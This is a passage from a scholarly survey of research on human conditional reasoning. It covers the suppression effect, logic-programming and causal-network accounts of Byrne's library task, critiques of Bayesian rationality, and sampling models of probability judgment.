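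The theory makes predictions that no standard logic makes. Thomas Hinterecker, Markus Knauff and Johnson-Laird tested them in 2016 with sentences about future events, such as that the United States will ratify the Kyoto protocol or global temperatures will reach a point of no return, or both. Participants accepted these conclusions at the following rates:

| Premise | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
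| A or B or both | Possibly A | 91% |
| A or B or both | Possibly B | 94% |
| A or B or both | Possibly A and B | 88% |
| A or B or both | Possibly neither | 18% |
| A or B but not both | A or B or both | 3% |
| A or B or both | A or B but not both | 24% |

The conclusions in the first three rows do not follow in any of the usual logics of possibility, because "A or B" can be true when B is true and A is impossible. The fifth inference is both logically valid and p-valid, yet almost everybody rejected it. Participants' probability estimates for the various combinations also added up to far more than 100%.

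Oaksford, Over and Cruz (2018), in *Paradigms, Possibilities, and Probabilities*, replied that these results do not affect the main claims of the probabilistic approach, which concern "if". They also asked what probability a statement like "possibly A and B" should have. If it is certain that two unrelated future events could both happen, its probability is 1 and the inference is p-valid. Until that question is answered, an experiment cannot show that p-validity fails. This reply is sound for the first three rows, but it does not explain the 3%.

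They attribute that result to the wording. In the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of English, they found "or both" with only 0.23% of the uses of "or", and "but not both" with even fewer. Participants who read "but not both" and are then offered "or both" may reject the conclusion simply because the phrases clash. Khemlani and colleagues answer that the phrases clash just as much in the opposite direction, where 24% accepted the conclusion. The clash may explain most of the rejections, but not the difference between acceptance rates of 3% and 24%.

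Oaksford, Over and Cruz also argue that the new theory leads to absurdities. Suppose we are told that Mary is in the library or working on her computer, and then learn from the library's website that it is closed. Anyone would conclude that she is at her computer. But on the new theory, the first statement validly implies that she is possibly in the library. Since she cannot be there, we ought to reject the first statement.

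They argue that a theory which adds new valid inferences to logic needs a proof that these inferences never lead to contradiction. They offer a simpler account, in which people call something possible when nothing they know rules it out. For example, a listener who has not seen the website can think that Mary might be in the library, but one who has seen it cannot. This account does not require a new meaning for "or".

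Hinterecker, Knauff and Johnson-Laird (2019), in *How to infer possibilities*, answered that their results refute the probabilistic theory wherever it applies to possibilities, that standard logics of possibility are the wrong norm for everyday inference, and that the demand for a complete and provably consistent system is "chimerical". Their strongest point is that the possibilities hold only by default. The information on the website then cancels one possibility and leaves the other, which is the right result, and it does not contradict what the listener heard about Mary.

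This answer allows new information to cancel a conclusion, so the conclusion is not valid in the sense that logicians or the older mental-model theory gave the word. It also brings the theory close to its critics' account, in which a possibility stands until something the reasoner knows rules it out. Both accounts therefore need to explain how knowledge rules a possibility out. Johnson-Laird and colleagues give the example "Pat visited Milan or she visited Italy". Nobody who hears this imagines Pat in Milan but not in Italy, because listeners know where Milan is and the fact comes to mind at the right moment. Johnson-Laird and colleagues call the process that blocks this model "modulation", but the name does not explain how the fact comes to mind, just as the table of 2000 does not explain how a reasoner knows the exception rate for her car.

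## Suppressed inferences: logic programming against causal networks, 1989 to 2016

One extra sentence can remind people of something that might block a conclusion, and they may then refuse to make even a modus ponens inference. In *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (1989), the psychologist Ruth Byrne told people that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Nearly all of them concluded that she will study late in the library. When Byrne added the rule "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38% drew that conclusion.

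The suppression of modus ponens was a surprise. According to *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, 89% to 100% of adults accept the inference in ordinary experiments, and some philosophers regard it as part of what "if" means.

Byrne also tried the rule "if she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library". Kristien Dieussaert and colleagues later repeated the experiment with more statistical power, and the table shows the share of their participants who drew each inference.

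| Inference | Essay rule only | With the textbook rule | With the library rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP (essay, so studies late) | 90% | 94% | 60% |
| MT (does not study late, so no essay) | 69% | 69% | 44% |
| AC (studies late, so essay) | 53% | 16% | 55% |
| DA (no essay, so does not study late) | 49% | 22% | 49% |

Psychologists call this the suppression effect. A closed library is a disabler, a condition that stops a cause from working, and thinking of a disabler suppresses MP and MT. The textbook is an alternative cause, which produces the same effect as the essay, and thinking of it suppresses AC and DA. In Byrne's experiment, only 4% of people accepted DA when given the textbook rule.

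Researchers had known since 1983 that alternative causes suppress AC and DA, and supporters of mental logic took this as evidence that the mind has no rules for those two inferences. Byrne replied that by the same reasoning it has no rule for MP either. She argued that people who know how libraries work build a mental model in which the student needs both an essay and an open library. A mental logician can answer that people still have the rule for MP but have come to doubt the premise about the essay. In *Suppression of Valid Inferences* (1994), Chan and Chua argued that neither explanation gave a principled account of how people interpret the added rule. They suggested that people weigh the premises by how salient their prior knowledge makes each one.

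Denise Cummins showed that inferences can be suppressed without the extra rule. In experiments she published in 1991 and 1995, participants saw a single conditional. Other people had already spent a minute on each rule, listing as many disablers or alternative causes as they could. For "if the key is turned, the car starts", most people can quickly think of disablers such as a flat battery or an empty tank. Participants accepted MP and MT less often for rules with many disablers, and AC and DA less often for rules with many alternative causes. Nobody had mentioned these conditions to the participants, so they must have supplied them from memory. Most later research on conditional inference has used Cummins's method.

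### The student as a logic program

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Keith Stenning and the logician Michiel van Lambalgen proposed that people who withdraw MP are reasoning correctly in a different logic. Their book *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008) contains the full account. They argue that people have to work out what a speaker means before they can reason from the speaker's sentences. One of their examples is a notice in London Underground trains that tells passengers to press the alarm button in an emergency and adds that the driver will stop if any part of the train is in a station. Taken literally, this means the train could never leave a station, but passengers understand that the driver will stop there if somebody presses the button.

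Their account uses logic programming, a way of reasoning with rules that computer scientists developed for databases and planning. On this account, every conditional contains a clause about exceptions, so "if p then q" becomes "if p, and nothing abnormal is the case, then q". People also reason as if their information were complete, and treat as false whatever they cannot derive from it. This is called closed-world reasoning. For example, when a timetable lists no train to London between 5:00 and 5:10, travellers conclude that there isn't one.

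Let p stand for "she has an essay", q for "she studies late in the library", r for "the library is open", and ab for "something abnormal prevents an essay from taking her there". The second rule has its own abnormality, ab′. The reasoner turns the premises into a program, then forms its completion by collecting all the conditions for each statement and replacing "if" with "if and only if". The reasoner then finds the minimal model, in which nothing is true or false unless the completion makes it so.

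| Step | Essay rule only | With the library rule |
|---|---|---|
| Program | p; if p and not-ab, then q; if false, then ab | The same, and also: if r and not-ab′, then q; if false, then ab′; if not-r, then ab; if not-p, then ab′ |
| Completion | p; q if and only if (p and not-ab); ab if and only if false | p; q if and only if (p and not-ab) or (r and not-ab′); ab if and only if not-r; ab′ if and only if not-p |
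| Minimal model | p true, ab false, q true | p true, ab′ false; r, ab and q undecided |

The line "if false, then ab" expresses the closed-world assumption. Its condition never holds, so ab is false unless another line can make it true. When the essay rule is the only rule, it reduces to "q if and only if p", and it follows that she will study late.

The library rule adds the line "if not-r, then ab", because a closed library would keep her away. The completion then simplifies to "q if and only if p and r". No line in the program has r as its conclusion, so r remains undecided, and so does q. The textbook rule (s for "she has a textbook") suggests no obstacle, so it adds no such line, and the completion simplifies to "q if and only if p or s".

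These three formulas determine which inferences go through.

| Extra rule | What the program amounts to | MP | MT | AC | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | q if and only if p | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Textbook | q if and only if p or s | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Library | q if and only if p and r | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In Dieussaert's data, the rate drops clearly wherever the table has "no" and stays the same or rises slightly wherever it has "yes". AC and DA are not fallacies here, because someone who assumes that an essay is her only reason for going to the library is right to infer from her presence there that she has one.

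MT and AC need a further step because they reason backwards from not-q or q. The reasoner assumes that she knows all the rules that lead to q, and asks which facts would have to hold for those rules to produce it. Stenning and van Lambalgen suggest that this step partly explains why people find backward inferences harder.

Dieussaert also let people choose compound answers. Given the textbook rule and told that she is studying late, 90.7% chose "she has an essay or a textbook". Told that she is not, 96.3% chose "she has neither". With the library rule, 56.9% answered MT with "she has no essay or the library is closed". The program yields all three answers, but Stenning and van Lambalgen warned against relying on these percentages, because participants could pick only one option and some options implied others.

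Their students also interviewed people as they reasoned. One participant, told that the student was not in the library, would not conclude that she had no essay, since it might be so short that she had already finished it. When the interviewer directed him back to the rule, he dropped these exceptions and drew the conclusion. This is good evidence that some people treat conditionals as rules with exceptions and can decide to ignore them.

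The logic can explain conflicting results because a theorist can revise the list of abnormalities after seeing people's answers. The library rule made no difference to DA in Dieussaert's data, but it reduced DA from 42% to 19% in another set of data that Stenning and van Lambalgen report. They suppose that the rule made people think of other reasons for going to the library, as one participant did say, and that this changed the list.

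### The student as a causal network

In a causal Bayesian network, arrows run from the essay and the textbook to studying late, and neither can lead the student to study late unless the library is open. Suppose she has an essay on half of all days and, independently, a textbook on half of them. When the library is open, each is enough to make her study late there with a probability of 0.9. The reasoner assumes the library is open until hearing the library rule, then lowers the probability that it is open to 0.6.

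With the library rule, the probability of the MP conclusion is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. For MT, the student has no essay on 50 days out of 100, and does not study late on any of them. She has an essay on the other 50 days, but studies late on only 27 of them. She is therefore not in the library on 73 days, and the probability that she has no essay on one of those days is 50/73, or 0.68.

An example with 400 days illustrates the textbook rule. She has both an essay and a textbook on 100 days and studies late on 99 of them. She has only an essay on another 100 and only a textbook on another 100, and she studies late on 90 of each. She has neither on the remaining 100 and does not study late. She therefore studies late on 279 days and has an essay on 189 of them, so the probability of the AC conclusion is 189/279, or 0.68.

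| Inference | Essay rule only | With the textbook rule | With the library rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| MT | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| AC | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| DA | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The values are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A disabler lowers P(q|p), which weakens MP and MT, and an alternative cause makes q more likely without p, which weakens AC and DA. The values of 1.00 are too high because the network includes no other reason for her to go to the library, and adding one would lower them. Weidenfeld (2003), in *Interpretation of and Reasoning with Conditionals*, tested the causal part of the explanation and found that when people can easily think of exceptions, they judge P(q|p) to be lower and accept valid inferences less often.

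The network does not explain why hearing the library rule should lower the chance that the library is open from 1 to 0.6, since the rule does not state that the library may be closed. *The suppression of Modus Ponens as a case of pragmatic preconditional reasoning* attributes the drop to conversation, because a speaker who mentions a requirement hints that it may not be met. If that is right, some wordings of the requirement should give a stronger hint than others, such as "if she studies late in the library, then it is open". An experiment supported this prediction. The reasoner therefore needs knowledge of speakers as well as libraries.

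The two accounts predict the same direction for every change in Byrne's task, so the task cannot be used to choose between them. Oaksford and Chater argued for causal networks in 2014 on other grounds. Stenning and van Lambalgen replied with *Logic programming, probability, and two-system accounts of reasoning* (2016), and Oaksford and Chater responded in the same journal with *Probabilities, Causation, and Logic Programming in Conditional Reasoning*.

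### Graded answers

Oaksford and Chater's first objection was that a logic program allows only three values (true, false and undecided), whereas people accept inferences to varying degrees. They put the rate of MP in Byrne's experiment at about 30% when people had the library rule. They argued that if q is undecided, the theory can predict a rate of 50% at best.

This argument is weak. Dieussaert found a rate of 60% for the same inference, and a Dutch experiment found 55%. "Undecided" also doesn't imply that half of the participants will accept the conclusion, since a person who cannot decide may say so. As Stenning and van Lambalgen had pointed out, these percentages are averages over people, so we can't infer anything about an individual from them. If 38% accept MP, everyone may be 38% confident, or 38% may have ignored the library and be certain.

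A 2007 study by Sonja Geiger and Klaus Oberauer provides a better argument. A theorist could use a logic program to predict degrees of suppression by counting the kinds of exception listed for each rule, with more kinds producing more suppression. Geiger and Oberauer varied the number of kinds separately from how often exceptions occur. When people knew the frequencies, only the frequencies mattered. Counting kinds would give ten breakdowns that hardly ever happen more weight than one that happens every week, though the weekly one should worry a driver more.

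In their reply, Stenning and van Lambalgen proposed that the mind also keeps statistics. They had shown that a simple neural network can run a logic program, and they suggested that some of its units could count how often each rule and each exception applies. They also described unpublished experiments in which people's ratings of the disablers' likelihood predicted their inferences better than the number of disablers alone did.

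Oaksford and Chater answered that the counting units were an ad hoc addition, which any theory could adopt, and that a causal model Philip Fernbach and Christopher Erb had published in 2013 already predicted the new result. In that model, the chance that a disabler blocks a cause is the probability that the disabler is present multiplied by the probability that it works when present. If the battery is flat on 5% of mornings and a flat battery stops the car 90% of the time, it blocks the key on 4.5% of mornings. If the tank is empty on 2% of mornings and an empty tank always stops the car, it blocks the key on 2%. The key then works with a probability of 0.955 × 0.98, or about 0.94, and people should accept MP to about that degree. The calculation accounts for both the number of disablers and their frequency.

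The objection therefore holds against the version of logic programming published in 2005 and 2008. The revised version can probably meet it, but only by adding the frequencies that a probabilistic theory uses from the start.

### Explaining away

A causal network also predicts explaining away, as with the flat battery and the empty tank. In the 400 days above, the student has a textbook on 189 of the 279 days when she studies late, so someone who finds her in the library should put the probability that she has a textbook at 0.68. Learning that she has an essay should lower that probability to 99/189, or 0.52.

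Nilufa Ali, Chater and Oaksford tested this in 2011. They gave adults pairs of conditionals that named two causes of one effect and told them that the effect had occurred. Participants who then learned that one cause was present rated the other cause much less likely than did participants who knew only that the effect had occurred. An earlier experiment by the same group found the same pattern in children.

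The logic program yields no such change. If the student is studying late, the program derives that she has an essay or a textbook but leaves each undecided. Learning that she has an essay still leaves the textbook undecided, because she may have both. The program would derive that she has no textbook only if "or" meant "one but not both", and the two rules don't imply that.

Mental-model theorists have a possible explanation, which is that people treat every possibility as equally likely. Given "essay, textbook or both", the textbook then has a probability of 2/3, which falls to 1/2 when people learn about the essay. Ali and her colleagues tested this explanation too and rejected it as a general account of their results.

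Stenning and van Lambalgen replied that logic programming can produce the effect. In their comparison, the reasoner first knows only the rule about the textbook, which lets her infer a textbook from the student's presence. She then learns of the essay, which blocks the inference. Oaksford and Chater objected that this is a different experiment, because Ali's participants had both rules from the start, and with both rules the textbook is undecided before and after the reasoner learns of the essay.

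Oaksford and Chater are right about this, and it is their strongest objection. But it applies only to logic programs without probabilities. They acknowledge that the computer scientist David Poole showed in 1993 that logic programs can represent any Bayesian network whose propositions have a limited number of values, if the programs' basic hypotheses have probabilities. Explaining away is therefore evidence that people weigh the possibilities, but not evidence against rules with exceptions or closed-world reasoning.

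Causal networks also have a problem, because people do not always follow the assumption about direct causes that the calculation depends on. Oaksford and Chater say that researchers have mostly explained the violations within the same framework, for instance by supposing that people have a further cause in mind. That is reasonable for a single experiment, but a theorist who can always add a hidden cause has much the same freedom to fit the data as one who can revise the list of abnormalities in a logic program.

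### Learning what is abnormal

A realistic logic program needs a separate abnormality for nearly every rule a person knows, and a list of what triggers each one. Oaksford and Chater doubted that the mind contains anything like this. Logic programmers write the list, but people have to learn that birds normally fly by seeing that most of them do. The theory doesn't explain how they learn this.

Chater and Oaksford compared abnormalities with hash coding, which lets a computer find a record quickly by computing its address from a description. Hash coding works well, but somebody has to know in advance which descriptions go with which records. Stenning and van Lambalgen called the comparison "egregiously misleading". They argued that Cummins's disablers are abnormalities, so her experiments are evidence for the theory. They also cited experiments in which people with autism, who often have difficulty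 with exceptions, responded differently from others in the suppression task.

The two sides disagreed about whether people store the exceptions they think of as a list attached to each rule. Cummins's procedure favours Oaksford and Chater. Her volunteers listed disablers for rules they had never seen before, so they can't have read them off a stored list. Oaksford and Chater think that people imagine the situation, recall things associated with it, and check whether each would stop the cause from working. The evidence from autism does not favour a list either. In a 2005 experiment by Oaksford and two colleagues, people with many schizotypal traits, which resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia, did not withdraw MP or MT for rules with many disablers, though alternative causes still reduced their AC and DA. Oaksford and Chater reproduced this result with a neural network by weakening the units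 that represented disablers.

Another of their arguments is less persuasive. They observed that ordinary language has hardly any words for abnormality apart from "broken" and "not working", and that a driver whose car fails to start is more likely to ask whether someone left the lights on. But a logic program would lead the driver to the same question, since it searches for a condition that makes the car abnormal, and that intermediate step need not have a name.

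Some exceptions have no discoverable cause. Oaksford usually buys his morning coffee at a particular café on his way to work. If he doesn't one day, a colleague watching him could not say why, and perhaps neither could he. A logic program can record only that the day was abnormal, whereas a probabilistic reasoner can conclude that the habit is a little less reliable than she thought. People need both responses. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune in 1846. They found no such disabler for Mercury's deviations, and physicists eventually replaced the theory.

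The objection about learning applies to causal networks as well. Stenning and van Lambalgen quoted Judea Pearl, who insists that causes cannot be inferred from data alone. Oaksford and Chater agreed. They held that people combine basic intuitions about causes with observation and with what others tell them. This describes where the network's arrows might come from, but it does not explain how people arrive at the right ones.

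### A disabler or an alternative?

"If the library stays open, she will study late" and "if she has a textbook to read, she will study late" have the same grammar. Whoever writes the program must already know that a closed library would keep the student away, whereas not having a textbook would not. Stenning and van Lambalgen say in a footnote that this has to come from general knowledge, because the form of the sentence doesn't show it.

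Oaksford and Chater objected that logic programming does not explain how people tell the two kinds of condition apart, and Stenning and van Lambalgen answered that networks have the same problem. The rejoinder denies this. A logic program treats the essay and the open library alike, as two conditions that must both hold, whereas a causal model treats the essay as a cause and the open library as only an enabling condition. A causal model therefore represents the difference better. But whoever draws the network must first decide which kind of condition the library is, so Stenning and van Lambalgen are right that networks do not explain how people tell either.

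Both sides also make the closed-world assumption. Oaksford and Chater grant that once people have built a small network from the premises and whatever they recall, they reason as if nothing else mattered. Explaining away depends on this assumption. Learning that someone studying late has an essay to write lowers the probability that she has a textbook to read, because the reasoner assumes the network includes the main reasons for studying late.

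Oaksford and Chater suggest that people think of disablers when their goals require it. They do not think the network contains every disabler a person knows, as it does in Fernbach and Erb's model, because working memory could not hold them all. If someone looking for the student hears from her mother that she has an essay, he will head for the library without considering whether it is open. If a friend then says he has just seen her across town, the searcher may realize the library could be closed and think of the places where she works when it is.

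Neither theory explains why a closed library comes to mind rather than a quarrel with the librarian or a burst pipe. In Oaksford and Chater's example, someone who learns that a particular bird cannot fly will think of an ostrich at a zoo but of a broken wing at a vet's surgery. A logic program could list both exceptions but could not rank them. A network could rank them if it contained the probabilities of ostriches at zoos and broken wings at the vet's, but it would need such probabilities for every other place where someone might come across a bird.

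## How a limited mind might find what is relevant, 2007 to 2020

What comes to mind when an expected conclusion fails depends on how people store and search their knowledge, a question Oaksford and Chater had deliberately left open. Their book *Bayesian Rationality* (2007) argues that people are rational because they deal well with uncertainty, and that everyday thought follows the patterns of probability theory with little or no arithmetic. People need to know what tends to cause what and what is evidence for what, but they don't need exact numbers.

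In their 2009 summary of the book, Oaksford and Chater describe someone watching a game of dice. The textbook model gives each face a probability of 1/6, which implies that a player is slightly more likely to throw at least one six in six throws (0.67) than at least two in twelve (0.62), a difference that hardly anyone can sense. The model also omits most of what the spectator knows, for instance that a die may roll off the table, or that a bad-tempered player may take a loss badly. Oaksford and Chater admit that probability theory does not solve the problem of representing such knowledge, but they think it provides a framework for fitting the knowledge together.

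### Objections to the book

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the summary with comments from other researchers, most of whom agreed that everyday reasoning is uncertain. Poletiek (2009), in *Popper's severity of test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing*, even found support in the work of Karl Popper, whose formula for how severely a result tests a hypothesis is equivalent to a standard Bayesian measure of confirmation. The harsher commentators questioned how much the models explain.

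David Danks and Frederick Eberhardt pointed out that for almost any answer a person gives, some set of prior beliefs makes it the correct Bayesian answer. Suppose a driver's car fails to start, and she puts the probability of a flat battery at 0.8. If a failure is twice as likely with a flat battery as without one, a theorist can explain her answer by assuming that her prior probability was 0.67. If she had said 0.2, the theorist could have assumed a prior of 0.11. A good fit between a Bayesian model and her answer is therefore weak evidence for the model unless the theorist has independent evidence of her prior.

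Klaus Oberauer made a similar complaint about conditional inference, where the 2000 model used three adjustable quantities to match four percentages. A person can accept or reject each of the four inferences, so there are 16 possible patterns of answers. In a harder test, Oberauer had fitted seven models to the frequencies of these patterns, and Oaksford and Chater's did worst. They replied that their revised model, in which a premise can lower trust in the rule, might do better, and that in one experiment they had matched 32 ratings with only nine adjustable quantities. Their strongest evidence on this point comes from experiments that fixed the probabilities in advance, such as the one with the two packs of 1,000 cards.

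Other critics thought that the mind still needs a logic. David O'Brien, who had developed a theory of mental logic with Martin Braine, said that Oaksford and Chater were attacking the material conditional, which his theory does not use. On his account, a reasoner judges "if p then q" by supposing p and seeing whether q follows with the help of other beliefs. Before using a belief, she asks whether it would still be true if p were, but she doesn't check everything she believes for consistency.

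Oaksford and Chater replied that this admits absurdities such as "if the sky is purple, then 2 is even", because 2 is even whatever one supposes. They also objected, more seriously, that q must still follow with certainty, so the theory cannot handle rules with exceptions. But checking only what one is about to use is sensible, and they later proposed something close to it. Its weakness is that the reasoner needs knowledge to do the checking. For example, she has to know about batteries to decide whether the battery would still be charged if the car had stood outside all winter.

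Wim De Neys added that people take longer over syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict, even when they answer in line with belief. He concluded that people are at least trying to be logical. Oaksford and Chater answered that a purely probabilistic reasoner could feel the same conflict, because an argument can be p-valid and still have an improbable conclusion. Their explanation is possible, but they offered it after the fact, and the small effect of logical form that Singmann and colleagues later measured also fits De Neys's view.

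Jonathan Evans agreed that people resemble Bayesians more than logicians, but he wanted to know what they actually do. He caricatured the method as observing some behaviour, assuming that it is rational, finding a theory that makes it so, and then "nothing else, apparently". Guy Politzer and Jean-François Bonnefon asked where conclusions come from. The 2000 model gives how strongly someone should believe that the car started once she has been presented with that conclusion, whereas mental logic and mental models describe how she might reach it herself.

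Oaksford and Chater answered that neither logic nor probability theory generates conclusions without an algorithm. They also defended explanations without mechanisms, such as the aerodynamic explanation of a bird's wing, which doesn't require the bird to calculate anything. Ulrike Hahn supported them, observing that predictions about reasoning had become much more exact once theorists stopped asking about mental steps. This is a good defence of the work on the selection task, but it is less useful for the problem of relevance, where the search itself needs explaining.

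Matt Jones and Bradley Love extended the complaint to Bayesian psychology as a whole in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They compared theorists who ignore mental processes with the behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour without referring to the mind. They also observed that Bayes' theorem does little by itself. In logarithms, it adds a score for how plausible a hypothesis was before the evidence to a score for how well it predicts the evidence. A Bayesian model's psychological content therefore comes from the choice of hypotheses and the source of the scores.

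Chater, Oaksford and four other Bayesians replied that the fundamentalists were imaginary, because Bayesian researchers already studied algorithms, paid attention to the environment and compared rival models. This is a fair description of the field and of Chater and Oaksford's own theory of syllogisms, which consists of quick rules. It is a weaker defence of their model of conditional inference, which originally specified no steps. In their 2001 review, Chater and Oaksford had already conceded Jones and Love's point about where the scores come from.

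### The cost of coherence

In a comment, Stenning and van Lambalgen showed how much a person would have to do to follow Bayesian theory strictly. Someone who hears that a student with an essay will study late in the library has probably not considered that the library might close. If she therefore gives closure a probability of 0, no later evidence can raise it, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the old probability, and any multiple of 0 is 0. To avoid this, she would need to assign a small probability in advance to a closed library, a burst pipe and every other exception she might ever think of, and keep all these probabilities consistent with one another.

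Oaksford and Chater accepted that an analysis of the premises alone cannot explain suppression, and took this as a sign of how much knowledge reasoning requires. In 2014 they went further and conceded that keeping everything a person believes coherent, meaning in line with the laws of probability, would be as intractable as the consistency checks in Reiter's default logic. The intractability of those checks had been one of their main objections to logic. For example, if a person is certain of each of her beliefs, her probabilities of 1 are coherent only if all those beliefs can be true together, so a quick general test of coherence would also be a quick test of consistency.

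Chater and Oaksford kept probability, partly because they had argued against Evans that a fast system and a deliberate system with different standards would end up contradicting each other. They proposed a single probabilistic standard for both. When someone deliberates about Tweety, "birds fly" means that a bird is very likely to fly. Learning that Tweety is an ostrich slightly lowers that probability in long-term memory, or adds a disabler, but it gives the deliberate system no reason to reject the rule as false.

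Critics had asked why more intelligent people give the logical answer to the selection task more often if nobody has a logical system. Oaksford and Chater compare logic to chess, a difficult skill that some people learn and that tells us little about the basic mechanisms of thought. The comparison is reasonable for formal logic, though it fits less well with the finding that people take longer over conflicts they have had no training to notice. A shared standard also only stops the two systems from contradicting each other, and doesn't reduce the work of searching for relevant beliefs.

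### The dappled mind

Oaksford and Chater turned to the philosophy of science to deal with the search. Fodor had modelled everyday thought on science, which he took to be one connected system. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects that picture of science. She holds that general theories are not strictly true, and that physicists make successful predictions with specific models, which may contradict one another. For example, physicists use several inconsistent models of the laser. She calls a world without a single set of laws "dappled".

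Oaksford and Chater proposed that the mind is dappled, whatever the world is like. Long-term memory holds fragments of knowledge that need not agree with one another, and a person builds a small model from some of them for the situation she is in. Only that model has to be consistent. A hiker, for example, can treat the ground as flat when she reads a map and the earth as round when she works out the time in Tokyo. Oaksford and Chater note the irony that Cartwright is a leading critic of Bayesian networks.

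In their example, Oaksford wants to drive to work. Being in the car with the key in his hand brings to mind what he needs to know, and his goal makes the car's color irrelevant. He thinks of no disablers until the car fails to start. Then he thinks of a flat battery, so he tries a push start and dismisses hot-wiring, which also needs a battery. If the push start fails, he has reached the limit of his knowledge and phones a breakdown service. A meteor may have gone through the engine, or a cosmic ray may have upset the car's computer, but finding that out would not help him get to work.

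This is a plausible description of a driver, and it answers part of Fodor's argument. Even if any belief might be relevant, a person doesn't have to consider them all when stopping early and asking for help usually works. But it helps less with the sentence about Peter changing the locks. A reader has no lock in front of her and no practical goal, yet she infers a quarrel at once. A defender could say that the story supplies the surroundings, but would then have to explain how a few words call up the right ones. Choosing which fragments to build a model from is also a problem of relevance.

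The proposal also weakens the Dutch book argument, one of Chater and Oaksford's justifications for probability. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 in one model and dry weather 0.5 in another would accept bets that together lose money whatever the weather. Oaksford and Chater could answer that she will seldom have to use both models at once. They called this part of their paper "highly speculative" and offered no experiments to support it.

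### Other people's knowledge

Reliance on other people's knowledge, as when a driver calls the breakdown service, became a larger part of the theory. In their 2020 review, Oaksford and Chater describe individual knowledge as shallow and fragmentary, with gaps that other people help to fill. They also say that a reasoner can use either logic or probability to detect that "the car starts when I turn the key" conflicts with the car's failure to start this morning, and to recognize that an empty tank would resolve the conflict. Neither determines which of the many possible resolutions the reasoner should prefer.

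People settle some of these questions by arguing. One person proposes an explanation, another raises an objection, and they need to consider only what is in dispute. For this to work, a listener has to judge how far to trust the speaker, and the review gives a Bayesian account of that judgment. Suppose a reliable mechanic says "flat battery" 95% of the time when the battery is flat and 5% of the time when it isn't, while an unreliable one says it half the time in either case. Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that her battery is flat, and then her mechanic says that it is. If she is 80% sure that he is reliable, she should now think there is an 86% chance that the battery is flat. If she is only 20% sure, the chance rises to 59%.

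In experiments by Hahn and Oaksford, people found the same argument more convincing when it came from a more reliable source. This is better evidence than there is for the dappled mind, but it concerns how people weigh advice once they have it. They still need to know that a mechanic is the right person to ask, and the mechanic has to find the relevant fact somehow.

### Thinking with a few samples

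Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist sympathetic to Bayesian models, had suggested in 2009 that theorists could find the missing mental steps in computer science, where programs also lack the resources to compute exact probabilities. One method used there is sampling, which means generating cases from a model and counting them. Adam Sanborn and Chater applied it to the mind in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016). They proposed that the brain imagines a few cases, among which the more likely ones turn up more often, and judges by those without calculating any probabilities.

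A method that physicists published in 1953 would let a mind draw cases in the right proportions without knowing their probabilities. John, for example, has three explanations for the new locks: a quarrel (probability 0.4), a burglary (0.3) and a jammed lock (0.3).

1. He starts with any explanation, such as the quarrel.
2. He thinks of an alternative, such as the jammed lock.
3. If the alternative is more plausible than the current explanation, he switches to it. If it is less plausible, he switches with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, here 0.3/0.4, or three times in four.
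4. He repeats the last two steps and notes where he is each time.

In the long run he will spend 40% of his time on the quarrel and 30% on each of the others, as long as he is equally likely to think of any explanation from any other. He compares only two explanations at a time, so he needs neither a complete list nor a total. According to *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations* (2017), the amount of computation such methods need depends on the number of samples, not on the size of the space of hypotheses. But no known method can guarantee quick approximate answers in general, so a small sample must sometimes be badly wrong.

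A small sample can still be good enough. John gets a key unless there was a quarrel, which is less likely than not, so his best choice is to ring Peter. If he decides by a single draw, he rings Peter 60% of the time. If he follows the majority of five draws, he does so 68% of the time, and with 25 draws about 85%. A single draw resembles one mental model, and Hattori had used small imagined samples in the same way for syllogisms. Sampling thus connects two of the approaches in the 2001 review, because a few plausible models can stand in for the probabilities.

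The search can get stuck when plausible explanations are very different from one another. If John changes one detail at a time, he can get from a quarrel to a favour only through an unlikely story in which a furious Peter does him a favour. If that story is 100 times less plausible than the quarrel, he will need about 100 attempts to move on from the quarrel, and until then he will consider no other explanation. *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations* proposes that the mind runs several searches in parallel, some of which shrink the differences in plausibility. Taking the fourth root, for example, turns a ratio of 100 into about 3. The proposal reproduces a pattern in how people search memory, with many short steps and an occasional long jump. According to the paper, however, researchers have not agreed on which algorithm people use.

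### Why small samples make incoherent judgments

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, asked how a person should turn a few samples into a probability. The obvious answer is the share of samples in which the event occurs, but small samples make this too extreme. An event with a probability of 0.1 fails to appear in five draws 59% of the time, and the person would then judge it impossible. Zhu and colleagues propose that people correct for this with a generic prior, a mild expectation that applies to any event. If the event occurs in S of N samples, the estimate is

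(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior. With β = 1, it works like two extra draws, one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, this reduces the average squared error for five draws from 0.033 to 0.024.

The correction makes single estimates more accurate but leaves them incoherent as a set. Suppose John draws five explanations and then judges each one separately.

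| Why Peter changed the locks | Draws out of five | Share of draws | Estimate with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have quarrelled | 2 | 0.40 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| A burglar took the spare keys | 2 | 0.40 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| The old lock jammed | 1 | 0.20 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Total | 5 | 1.00 | 8/7 = 1.14 |

The total is 8/7 whichever five explanations he draws, because he adds the prior once for every question. If he bought three tickets at prices he thought fair, each paying £1 if a different one of the explanations is right, he would spend £1.14 to win £1. But his estimates for "they quarrelled" (3/7) and "they did not quarrel" (4/7) add up to 1.

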